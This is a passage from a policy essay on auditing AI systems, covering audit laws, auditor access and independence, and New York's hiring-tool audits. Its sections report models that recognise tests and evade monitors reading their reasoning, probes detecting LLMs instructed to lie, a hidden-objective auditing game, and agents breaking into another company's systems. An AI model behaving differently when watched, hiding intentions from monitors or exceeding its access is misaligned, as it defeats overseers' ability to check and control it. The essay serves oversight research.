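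The measures also bar the same firm, its affiliates and the same lead auditor from auditing one organisation more than three times in a row, or more than twice on a stricter reading of the Chinese text. The firm can't pass the work on to another firm. Illinois doesn't limit consecutive audits, so a developer there could keep the same auditor for decades. A Chinese company that hires a firm for an audit every two years could keep the same one for about six years at most, while EU law allows auditors of large platforms ten.

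Suppose an employer in Shanghai used the CV tool. The generative AI measures might not apply, because the tool serves recruiters and not the public, but CVs are personal information. The guidelines that accompany the audit measures cover automated decisions, including whether they are transparent and fair. An auditor could therefore check whether the employer assessed the tool's effects beforehand, and whether applicants can get an explanation or refuse a decision made by software alone. The audit measures set no limit on the gap between men's and women's scores, and they don't require the employer to publish the report, so rejected applicants would probably never see it.

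Serious violations of the *Personal Information Protection Law* can bring fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover. Regulators can also suspend the business and fine the managers responsible. These penalties threaten a large company far more than anything in the Illinois law, but the Chinese law protects personal data and does not address most catastrophic risks.

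### Who does what under each law

The FRONTIER Act is the only entry in the table that is still a bill.

| Law | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who pays | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, on topics the state lists | An outside auditor the developer chooses | The developer | The state attorney general |
| California SB 53 | The developer, on topics the state lists | The developer; no outside audit required | The developer | The state attorney general |
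| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | State working groups, for verification organisations; the state, for registered auditors | Registered private auditors | Whoever commissions the audit | The state, which can act against unregistered auditors |
| Virginia HB 797 | Undecided; the state is studying licences | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, within federal minimum rules; licensed organisations also judge whether its framework is adequate | Outside auditors and, for the largest developers, licensed organisations | The developer | The federal government and participating state attorneys general |
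| China's rules for public generative AI | The state | The company or a firm it hires, then the CAC | The company, for its own assessment | The CAC and other authorities |
| China's routine personal-information audits | The state | The company's staff or a firm it hires | The company | The CAC and other authorities |
| China's ordered personal-information audits | The state | An outside professional firm | The company | The CAC and other authorities |

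## What evidence each level can reach

A developer's staff can look at almost anything inside the company, a hired auditor sees what the contract allows, and a foreign inspector usually sees the least. Audits of some claims therefore get weaker as the auditor gets further from the company, but not audits of every claim, because the developer doesn't always hold the evidence that matters.

### The argument against black-box audits

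In early 2024, most outside audits of leading models consisted of sending prompts and reading the answers. Casper and colleagues argued that this black-box access was not enough, because an auditor who finds no fault this way has learned little. Guessing at prompts covers only a tiny share of the possible ones. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would most increase the chance of a forbidden answer, and can search the model's internals for knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers. Documents such as the developer's own test results also help the auditor decide where to look for weaknesses.

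*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an auditing game in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found it, while a team that could only query the model did not.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, which Sarah Cen also co-wrote, is more favourable to black-box audits. The same test works on any kind of model, companies risk less by allowing it, and repeated queries show how the system would behave in practice. The last advantage depends on the company passing on the model's real answers and on the model behaving normally during a test, and auditors can't assume either.

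### How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

Companies resist giving auditors access because they want to protect trade secrets and private data. Goyal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford therefore asked whether an auditor could make up for limited access with more data or computing power.

In place of a human auditor they used a probe, a small neural network trained to do one auditing task. They varied three things:

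- **Access:** how much of the audited model the probe could see. It started with the final answer, then got the score or probabilities behind the answer, and then the hidden layers, which are the intermediate steps between input and answer. They revealed these layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.
- **Data:** how many queries or conversations the probe could use.
- **Computing power:** how large the probe was.

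They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices, on three tasks.

The first task was to measure bias. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models that make a yes-or-no prediction from five numbers, one of which shows which of two groups a person belongs to. They deliberately gave the models different fairness gaps:

fairness gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

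The probe had to estimate each model's gap from between 4 and 100 queries.

The second task was to catch a cheating company. For this, the researchers trained 1,500 similar models. Half of the responses the probe received were genuine, and the other half were the model's responses to a different input. The researchers chose an input that reversed the decision but left the model about equally confident, which made the false answer plausible. In an audit of the CV-screening tool, the software firm might cheat this way by returning a man's result when the auditor submits a woman's CV.

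The third task was to detect lies by four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked each model whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer honestly or to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model had been told to deceive and otherwise got that statement right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

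The table shows the average error for the bias task, where the gap runs from 0 to 1. For the other two tasks, the score is the chance that the probe rates a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Effect of more access | Effect of more data | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring bias | Error fell by 0.01–0.03 | Error fell by 0.04–0.10, except with small probes | Error fell by 0.02–0.10 |
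| Catching swapped answers | Average score rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helped up to about 100 queries per model, once the probe saw more than yes or no | Rarely helped |
| Detecting lies | The first hidden layer added 0.13, and each further layer 0.01 or less | Going from 100 to 3,000 conversations added 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Added at most 0.035, using 3,000 conversations |

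Data and computing power could replace deeper access to a model when auditors measure its bias. With 100 queries and a large probe, the model's answers alone gave an accurate estimate of the fairness gap. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of those answers.

A probe given only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing at detecting swapped answers, however many queries it had. Access to the hidden layer nearest the input helped, probably because that layer keeps traces of the input that later layers lose. But the imaginary developer in this experiment faked only the input and gave the auditor the model's real internal data for that fake input. A real developer could try to forge the internal data as well, though keeping the forgery consistent over many queries would be hard. An auditor who can run the model independently is better protected against such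 forgery.

For detecting lies, more data only partly made up for less access to the model. A probe with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers scored 0.90 on average, while one with 100 conversations and a single hidden layer scored 0.92. With 3,000 conversations and a single hidden layer, the score was 0.98. A company could therefore offer one layer and plenty of conversations instead of opening the whole model. This would not work equally well for every model. On Mistral's, deeper layers kept helping, and more data could make up for missing layers.

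The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. Even with full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When the lie was a model under pressure giving a different answer from its usual one, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More data often made the results slightly worse, perhaps because the probes learned features specific to the lies in their training data. An auditor can't know in advance how a model will lie, so these detectors are not yet reliable enough for an auditor to pass or fail a model based on their results.

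The study doesn't refute Casper and colleagues, because its first two tasks used tiny models and invented data, and none of the three concerned weapons. It also tested only access to a model's internal data, whereas Casper and colleagues want auditors to be able to attack the model using its weights, train it further and read the developer's documents as well. Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify the access, data and computing power each kind of audit needs. The White House Accord specifies none of these.

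### What a bias audit of the hiring tool needs

The CV tool shows why the weights can be the wrong evidence to ask for. In an invented example, 1,000 people apply to an employer in New York, and the tool chooses 210 of them for interviews.

| Applicants | Applied | Chosen | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 400 | 60 | 60 ÷ 400 = 15% |
| Men | 600 | 150 | 150 ÷ 600 = 25% |

The selection rate was 15% for women and 25% for men, a ratio of 0.60. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US employment regulators adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign.

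To calculate the ratio, the auditor needs only each applicant's sex and result. The employer has this information or can collect it, but the US developer of the underlying model has probably never seen it. An auditor with all the model's weights but no applicant records couldn't calculate the ratio, because it depends on who applied and how many people the employer wanted to interview.

A second employer could use the same software, with identical weights, and get a different ratio. If 200 women and 200 men applied and the tool chose 90 women and 100 men, the selection rates would be 45% and 50%, and the ratio would be 0.90. The second employer would pass the four-fifths test, while the first would have a problem to investigate.

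The number of records matters too. If the first employer shared results for only 40 women and 60 men, and the tool had chosen 6 of the women and 15 of the men, the ratio would still be 0.60. But choosing four more women would close the gap, compared with 40 more in the full records, so the smaller sample's result could easily be due to chance.

The ratio doesn't show why the gap exists. The men may have had more relevant experience, or the scoring formula may be at fault. To find out, the auditor would need the CVs and probably the formula, and could also test the tool with matched pairs of CVs. The auditor wouldn't need the weights of the general-purpose model for this, although they might help if the fault lay in how that model summarises CVs.

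### Six claims and who can check them

The table compares six claims as of early December 2026. It counts the EU's AI Office as an international body because it acts for 27 states. "Company" means internal auditors and outside auditors the company invites.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Who holds it | Can a company get it? | Can a national authority get it? | Can an international body get it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
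| The hiring tool does not disadvantage women | Applicants' sex, CVs and results | Employers | The employer can; the software firm may need the employer's help | Yes, by investigating an employer, usually after a complaint | No |
| Safeguards stop weapons help | Tests with and without filters; intelligence about attackers | The developer; intelligence services | Yes, except for secret intelligence | US and British testers need the developer's consent to test the model without its filters | The AI Office can demand access to the model |
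| The model on sale has the safeguards that auditors tested | Settings, logs and tests of the live system | The developer; users can test the live system | Yes | Partly; the settings and logs usually require consent | The AI Office can demand them |
| The developer followed its own safety framework | Test records, release decisions and interviews | The developer | Yes | Partly; Illinois will get redacted audit reports from 2028 | The AI Office can request documents |
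| AI has not doubled the developer's rate of progress | Scores of unreleased models, training records and interviews | The developer | Yes | US and British officials depend largely on consent | Perhaps the AI Office, if it needs them to check compliance |
| A public chatbot refuses forbidden questions | Answers to a large set of questions | Anyone who can use the chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Auditors at every level can check the last claim equally well, because they can all ask the chatbot the same questions. For the hiring tool, the employer and a local regulator are both better placed to gather evidence than the developer of the underlying model.

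The developer has the model and intelligence services have the information about attackers, so nobody has all the evidence for the weapons claim. A joint team could combine the two. The AI Office can demand access to the model but would probably need a member state to share the intelligence.

Checking the fourth and fifth claims requires records of what happened inside the company. An outsider with unlimited queries to a model still couldn't learn, for example, that a manager had cut a month of safety testing to a week.

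### What METR saw at Anthropic

An outsider can learn a lot about a company that invites it in, as METR did at Anthropic in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI.

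*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the data included scores for unreleased models and the dates when models became available to most employees. These dates matter because a model can help build its successor before the public knows the first model exists. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records and staff.

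Most of the team thought Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. In their main analysis, scores on a combined benchmark index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

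The assessment has some features of a compliance audit because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic meets the threshold when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who has colleagues at METR but did not work on the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

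In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a doubling and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. In early November, according to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and the models it expected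 to build, not by its current ones. Someone testing only the public models could not have shown how close the company was to its threshold.

### What Anthropic kept from the public

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and tell readers which findings depended on redacted material.

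Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. The concern is reasonable, because a report on what speeds up AI research could add to the risk METR was studying. But the information is also commercially valuable, and outsiders can't tell how much of it had to stay secret.

Companies can give evaluators deep access without heavily redacting the published findings. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators access to internal models and their raw written reasoning. Except where the report notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The report covered the risk that AI agents inside the companies would misbehave, and information about that may be less useful to competitors than a description of how to speed up research.

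An invited auditor also depends on the company's continued cooperation. Midway through the autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion about the division, and Bot Mutiny notes that the final report does not verify it.

At national level, a UK parliamentary committee got less information from Anthropic than METR did. The chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote to the company about the redactions on 27 November. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others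 to verify. The refusal doesn't show what a regulator with legal powers could obtain, but Britain has no regulator that can demand access to frontier models.

Working inside a company doesn't guarantee good access either. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, METR ran the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could examine only seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. California had no right to a report under SB 53 because the incident didn't meet the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

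### When a model recognises the test

An auditor with extensive access may still get misleading results if the model can tell it is being tested. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. A year later, Apollo Research found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast.

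OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that GPT-6 Astra could already recognise tests without mentioning it, so counting visible signs may underestimate how often a model recognises a test.

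Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 5% of relevant conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 800 of an auditor's 1,000 tests, the auditor should expect about 10 failures from the other 200 and will report a rate of 1%. Running 100,000 similar tests would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 5%. A company, a government and an international inspector would all get the same false result from these tests.

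The developer can best reduce the problem, because it can compare test results with records of ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, includes a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating how the company's staff use Codex, its coding agent. An outside auditor would need access to such records to do the same.

An auditor can also look for signs of pretence in a model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI's review of GPT-5's reasoning helped the evaluators decide that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made them more confident that the results weren't misleading. Reading a model's reasoning becomes less useful as models get better at hiding their intentions from monitors. Watching what a model does still helps, and Mowshowitz thinks monitors that see both reasoning and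 actions can catch some attempts at sabotage or escape. The lie detectors in the study by Goyal and colleagues might add evidence, but they did poorly on unfamiliar lies.

In September, OpenAI added a warning to the GPT-6 Astra card that observing no failures does not prove the model is reliable across settings. An auditor who finds no dangerous answers in 1,000 tests should therefore report only that result and describe how realistic the tests were. The selection-rate ratio for the CV tool is less affected by this problem because it can come from decisions about real applicants made before anyone announced an audit.

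## Whether the auditor is independent of the audited

An auditor who needs the client's business next year may write a different report from one who doesn't, even if both see the same evidence. People who want to move audits away from the company hope to remove that pressure, but an auditor can depend on others in several ways.

An auditor's independence depends on who pays the auditor, who chooses the auditor, who can fire the auditor's staff or might hire them later, and whether politicians can change or suppress the findings. A reform can fix one of these problems and leave the rest. If an industry levy paid for audits of the CV-screening tool but the software firm still chose the auditor, a lenient auditor would still get more work. A civil servant takes no money from a frontier developer, but may hope for a job there or have a minister who wants good news.

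### The experiment in Gujarat

The best test of whether such reforms make auditors more honest comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to undergo a yearly audit, and most of the plants in the test had to hire a private firm to do it. The auditor measures pollution in three seasons and reports to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to have technical qualifications, allowed the regulator to strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row.

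*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that a plant could buy an audit report for as little as $200 to $300, although an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements and made up the results.

Together with the regulator, the researchers tested a different system on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose 233 plants for new rules in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

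- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
- In the second year, accuracy affected pay. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

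Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants under the old rules, which allowed a comparison.

| Measurement | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings that fell in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

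The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the reform didn't simply attract more honest firms. Because the same auditors did better work when honesty no longer lost them business, the result also counts against the view, which Duflo and colleagues cite from earlier research, that auditors who are close to their clients find it psychologically impossible to be impartial.

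The plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the improvement, most of which was in water pollution. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

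The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Some evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself, since the pollution they reported jumped when those payments began. The changes also support each other. A flat fee from a central fund does little if the plant can still choose a lenient auditor, and a randomly assigned auditor may still take a bribe if nobody repeats the readings. Gujarat already limited how long a plant could keep its auditor, and that wasn't enough.

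### How far pollution readings resemble AI audits

A bias audit of the CV tool is fairly similar to a pollution reading. A second auditor can recalculate the selection rates for men and women from the same records, and there are many employers to audit. New York City could assign auditors to employers, pay them from a common fund and have someone repeat one audit in five. It would also have to specify which jobs and months each audit covers, because even an honest auditor can calculate a misleading ratio from records that favour the employer.

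The claim about biological weapons is much less like a pollution reading. There is no agreed unit for how much help a model gives an attacker. If a second team gets a dangerous answer that the first team missed, the first team may have been lenient, less skilled or unlucky, and cutting its pay would punish it equally in each case. The developer may also have changed a filter between the two tests.

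Back-checks also deter less when there are few audits. If each reading has a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>) of facing at least one, while an auditor who goes easy on a single frontier developer has only a 20% chance. With only a handful of frontier audits each year, a regulator could have a second team check every one, but doing so would take twice as many of the rarest experts.

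Random assignment is also harder with so few auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a few organisations can audit a frontier model, and some of them may have worked for the developer before. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's affairs, as financial auditors do. Longer assignments would suit audits of frontier developers, whose systems take months to understand.

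They also point out that an audit firm's reputation may count for more in a market with few firms, but add that recent American history shows that reputation doesn't keep reports reliable without public oversight.

### Breast implants and the 737 MAX

Two product scandals show how checking can fail when a regulator leaves it to others. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women and filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that PIP chose and paid, had certified the company's quality system.

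TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, so the company could hide the industrial silicone and show documents for the approved gel. The certifier didn't test finished implants or read the purchasing records, which could have revealed that PIP was buying too little approved gel. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures.

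TÜV Rheinland maintains that PIP deceived it. In 2017, the European Court of Justice ruled that the law at the time didn't oblige a notified body to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records unless it had evidence that something was wrong. A certifier that a company can replace has little reason to do more than the law requires, and here the law required too little, though nobody can prove that the fees made the certifier less inclined to investigate. EU law now requires an unannounced audit of such manufacturers at least once every five years.

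The AI Act lets providers choose their notified bodies. If an auditor announces a visit to a frontier developer, staff could switch any disabled filters back on the day before, and the auditor would find every filter running.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees approve parts of the 737 MAX on its behalf. Boeing selected, paid and managed these employees. During development, Boeing gave a piece of flight-control software much more power to push the plane's nose down, and the software could act on a faulty reading from a single sensor. The FAA officials responsible for the certification didn't fully understand the change. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

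The FAA was formally in charge of approving Boeing's aircraft, but it relied on Boeing employees who could lose a promotion for delaying one. An international panel of aviation authorities later found signs of undue pressure on these employees. In a survey Boeing had conducted in 2016, 39% of respondents said they had perceived such pressure.

Congress continued to let manufacturers' employees act on the FAA's behalf, because the agency couldn't have replaced so many engineers. But a December 2020 law made the FAA approve each of these employees, barred companies from interfering with their work, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. An AI authority that had to rely on a developer's engineers could adopt the same rules.

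### How financial audit law responded

Financial auditors have had the same conflict of interest for much longer. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, so an auditor who upset the managers risked losing both. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which changed several things at once:

- A committee of independent board members, instead of the managers, appoints the auditor and sets the fee.
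- Auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit.
- The partner who leads an audit has to hand it over after five years.
- An auditor who takes a senior finance job at a client may have to wait a year, or the firm can't audit that client.
- A new oversight board, the PCAOB, registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them. A levy on companies and brokers funds it.

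The company still chooses and pays its auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator asked Congress to make companies change audit firms regularly. Congress didn't do so. A 2014 EU law generally requires listed companies to change firms after ten years. Member states may allow longer periods, but Germany abolished its extensions after the Wirecard fraud.

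These rules haven't made financial audits reliable. When the PCAOB inspected a selection of audits in 2023, it found that in 46% of them the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board deliberately picks many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The inspections did expose the poor work, but no comparable body inspects AI auditors yet.

The White House Accord adopts one element of this reform by having the auditor report to an independent committee of the board. But the Accord doesn't require the committee to choose the auditor. The EU's Digital Services Act limits what else an auditor may sell to a platform, although platforms still pay for their own audits.

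### Pressure on government testers

A government body that doesn't depend on the companies it tests may still face pressure from the government. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House from CAISSI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

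In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre had no permanent leader. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next had resigned after a few months. CAISSI had also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

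Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It replied with a statement that President Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had ordered his science advisers to report on risks, and would ensure continued US leadership.

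The evidence for the new reporting lines comes from unnamed officials, and none is reported to have described a changed or suppressed test result. Governments also have good reasons to coordinate their testers, especially when several agencies share the work. But since CAISSI no longer publishes its findings, outsiders could not tell if someone altered one. It stopped publishing before the reported move, so the new reporting lines may not be the cause.

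Moving an audit from a company to a state can therefore replace commercial pressure with political pressure. The two pressures can have the same effect if a government thinks its leading developers must not fall behind foreign rivals. A law could protect a testing body by giving it a director on a fixed term, a budget that doesn't depend on the White House, and a duty to publish its results by a set date with only the dangerous details removed. Britain's AI Security Institute has no such legal protection either.

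### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on staff to answer their questions honestly, and those staff depend on the company for their jobs. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation, though none of the three was strictly an internal auditor.

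OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired committed a "breach of trust". Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company also described a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI did not disclose the specific reasons for the dismissals or link them to METR.

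The three give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He added, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni believes the company punished them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that Korbak tried to follow the company's policies, which it was still developing during the METR investigation. They say Balesni, who was working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable to human monitors, removed sensitive details before sharing material and understood that senior managers supported the work.

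Wang's case involved an executive's inbox that she could access for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove her access, but it hadn't. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. The three also deny leaking information about OpenAI's models to the press.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to protect its secrets, and an employee who gives an auditor information without permission may have broken a reasonable rule. But outsiders can't settle the matter from the two sets of statements, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the three have an interest in defending their conduct.

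Even if OpenAI is right about all three, the dismissals could make audits harder, because other employees who don't know what is allowed may give the next auditor short answers. The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep chief executive Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. OpenAI denies that it has abandoned its safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

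An audit contract could prevent some of these disputes by listing what staff may tell the auditor and naming someone outside management to rule on doubtful cases. The law could also help. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. It doesn't list private auditors, so an employee who warned only the auditor might not be protected.

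### Which remedies suit which level

No single remedy suits every level, because the pressure comes from different people.

| Remedy | Company and the auditors it hires | National authorities and licensed auditors | International bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors | The board can choose instead of the managers, but the company still chooses | Well suited to hiring tools; for frontier developers, only from a short list and for several years | The EU's AI Office can already choose its own experts |
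| Pooled fees | Possible through an industry group, if outsiders control the money | Strong if the law fixes the fee and the fund | Contributions from member states, which could withhold them |
| Rotation | Changing the lead auditor keeps the firm's knowledge | Weak alone, as in Gujarat | Useful for mixing inspectors from different countries |
| Back-checks | The external auditor can repeat some of the internal team's tests | Strongest where results are easy to measure | Institutes can repeat each other's tests if they agree on methods |
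| Protected disclosure | Most needed here, for staff who talk to auditors | Also needed for government testers | Depends on the law of each member state |

Licensed private auditors of hiring tools could adopt almost all of the Gujarat package, with employers paying a standard fee into the common fund. An honest auditor would then lose nothing by reporting a large gap between men and women. This would improve the audits more than giving them to a public inspector who could visit only a few employers.

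Rotating audit firms is the least promising remedy for frontier developers. If only three firms can do the work, a strict limit on repeat audits, like China's for personal information audits, could force a developer to replace the only audit team that understands its models. A better approach would be to change the lead auditor every few years and add the waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues want for people who move between auditors and developers.

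The six signatories of the White House Accord could make their auditors more independent without waiting for a law. Their board committees could choose the auditors this month, sign multi-year contracts that managers can't cancel over a bad report, and let a second team repeat some of the tests. The companies could also pay into a common fund through the Frontier Model Forum, but an industry group would hold the money, so people from outside the industry would have to decide who gets the work.

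A state can go further by assigning the auditor and setting the fee by law. It should also give its own testers a protected budget and a duty to publish. Otherwise, a developer that can no longer buy a lenient audit may get one through friends in government.

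## Whether anyone acts on what an audit finds

Honest audits worked in Gujarat partly because the dirtiest plants feared the regulator's penalties. Even an independent auditor with good evidence achieves little if nobody uses the report. Four things have to happen before an audit protects anyone:

1. A company has a duty to get something audited, and accepts that the duty applies to it.
2. An auditor does the work properly.
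3. The finding reaches someone who can act on it.
4. That person gets the fault corrected or punishes the company, and later checks that the correction lasted.

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial software, and its record shows failures at all four steps.

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to choose among job applicants or staff seeking promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool.

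If the tool selects people, the auditor compares selection rates by sex and race, as in the example of the 1,000 applicants. If the tool scores people, as the CV-screening tool does, the auditor compares the share of each sex and racial group that scores above the median. The law calls the resulting ratio an impact ratio.

Scoring above the median can be a poor guide to who gets an interview. Suppose 400 women and 600 men apply, and 190 of the women and 310 of the men score above the median. The rates are 47.5% and 51.7%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.92, above the four-fifths mark of 0.80. But if the employer interviews only the 50 highest scorers, and they are 10 women and 40 men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.38. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) lists several weaknesses in the New York audits, including measures that don't match how employers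 use the tools. Another is missing data on applicants' sex or race, which could hide ratios below 0.80.

The law sets no pass mark, so an employer whose tool selects 15% of women and 25% of men can publish the ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool. Other laws prohibit discrimination, but the city department that enforces the audit law doesn't enforce the federal ones. The audit law relies on applicants to read the results and avoid biased employers, and on the fear of lawsuits to make employers choose fairer tools.

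### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that interviews whoever tops a CV tool's ranking therefore needs an audit, but another employer using the same tool does not if it says its recruiters give the ranking and the cover letter equal weight, which an outsider can hardly check.

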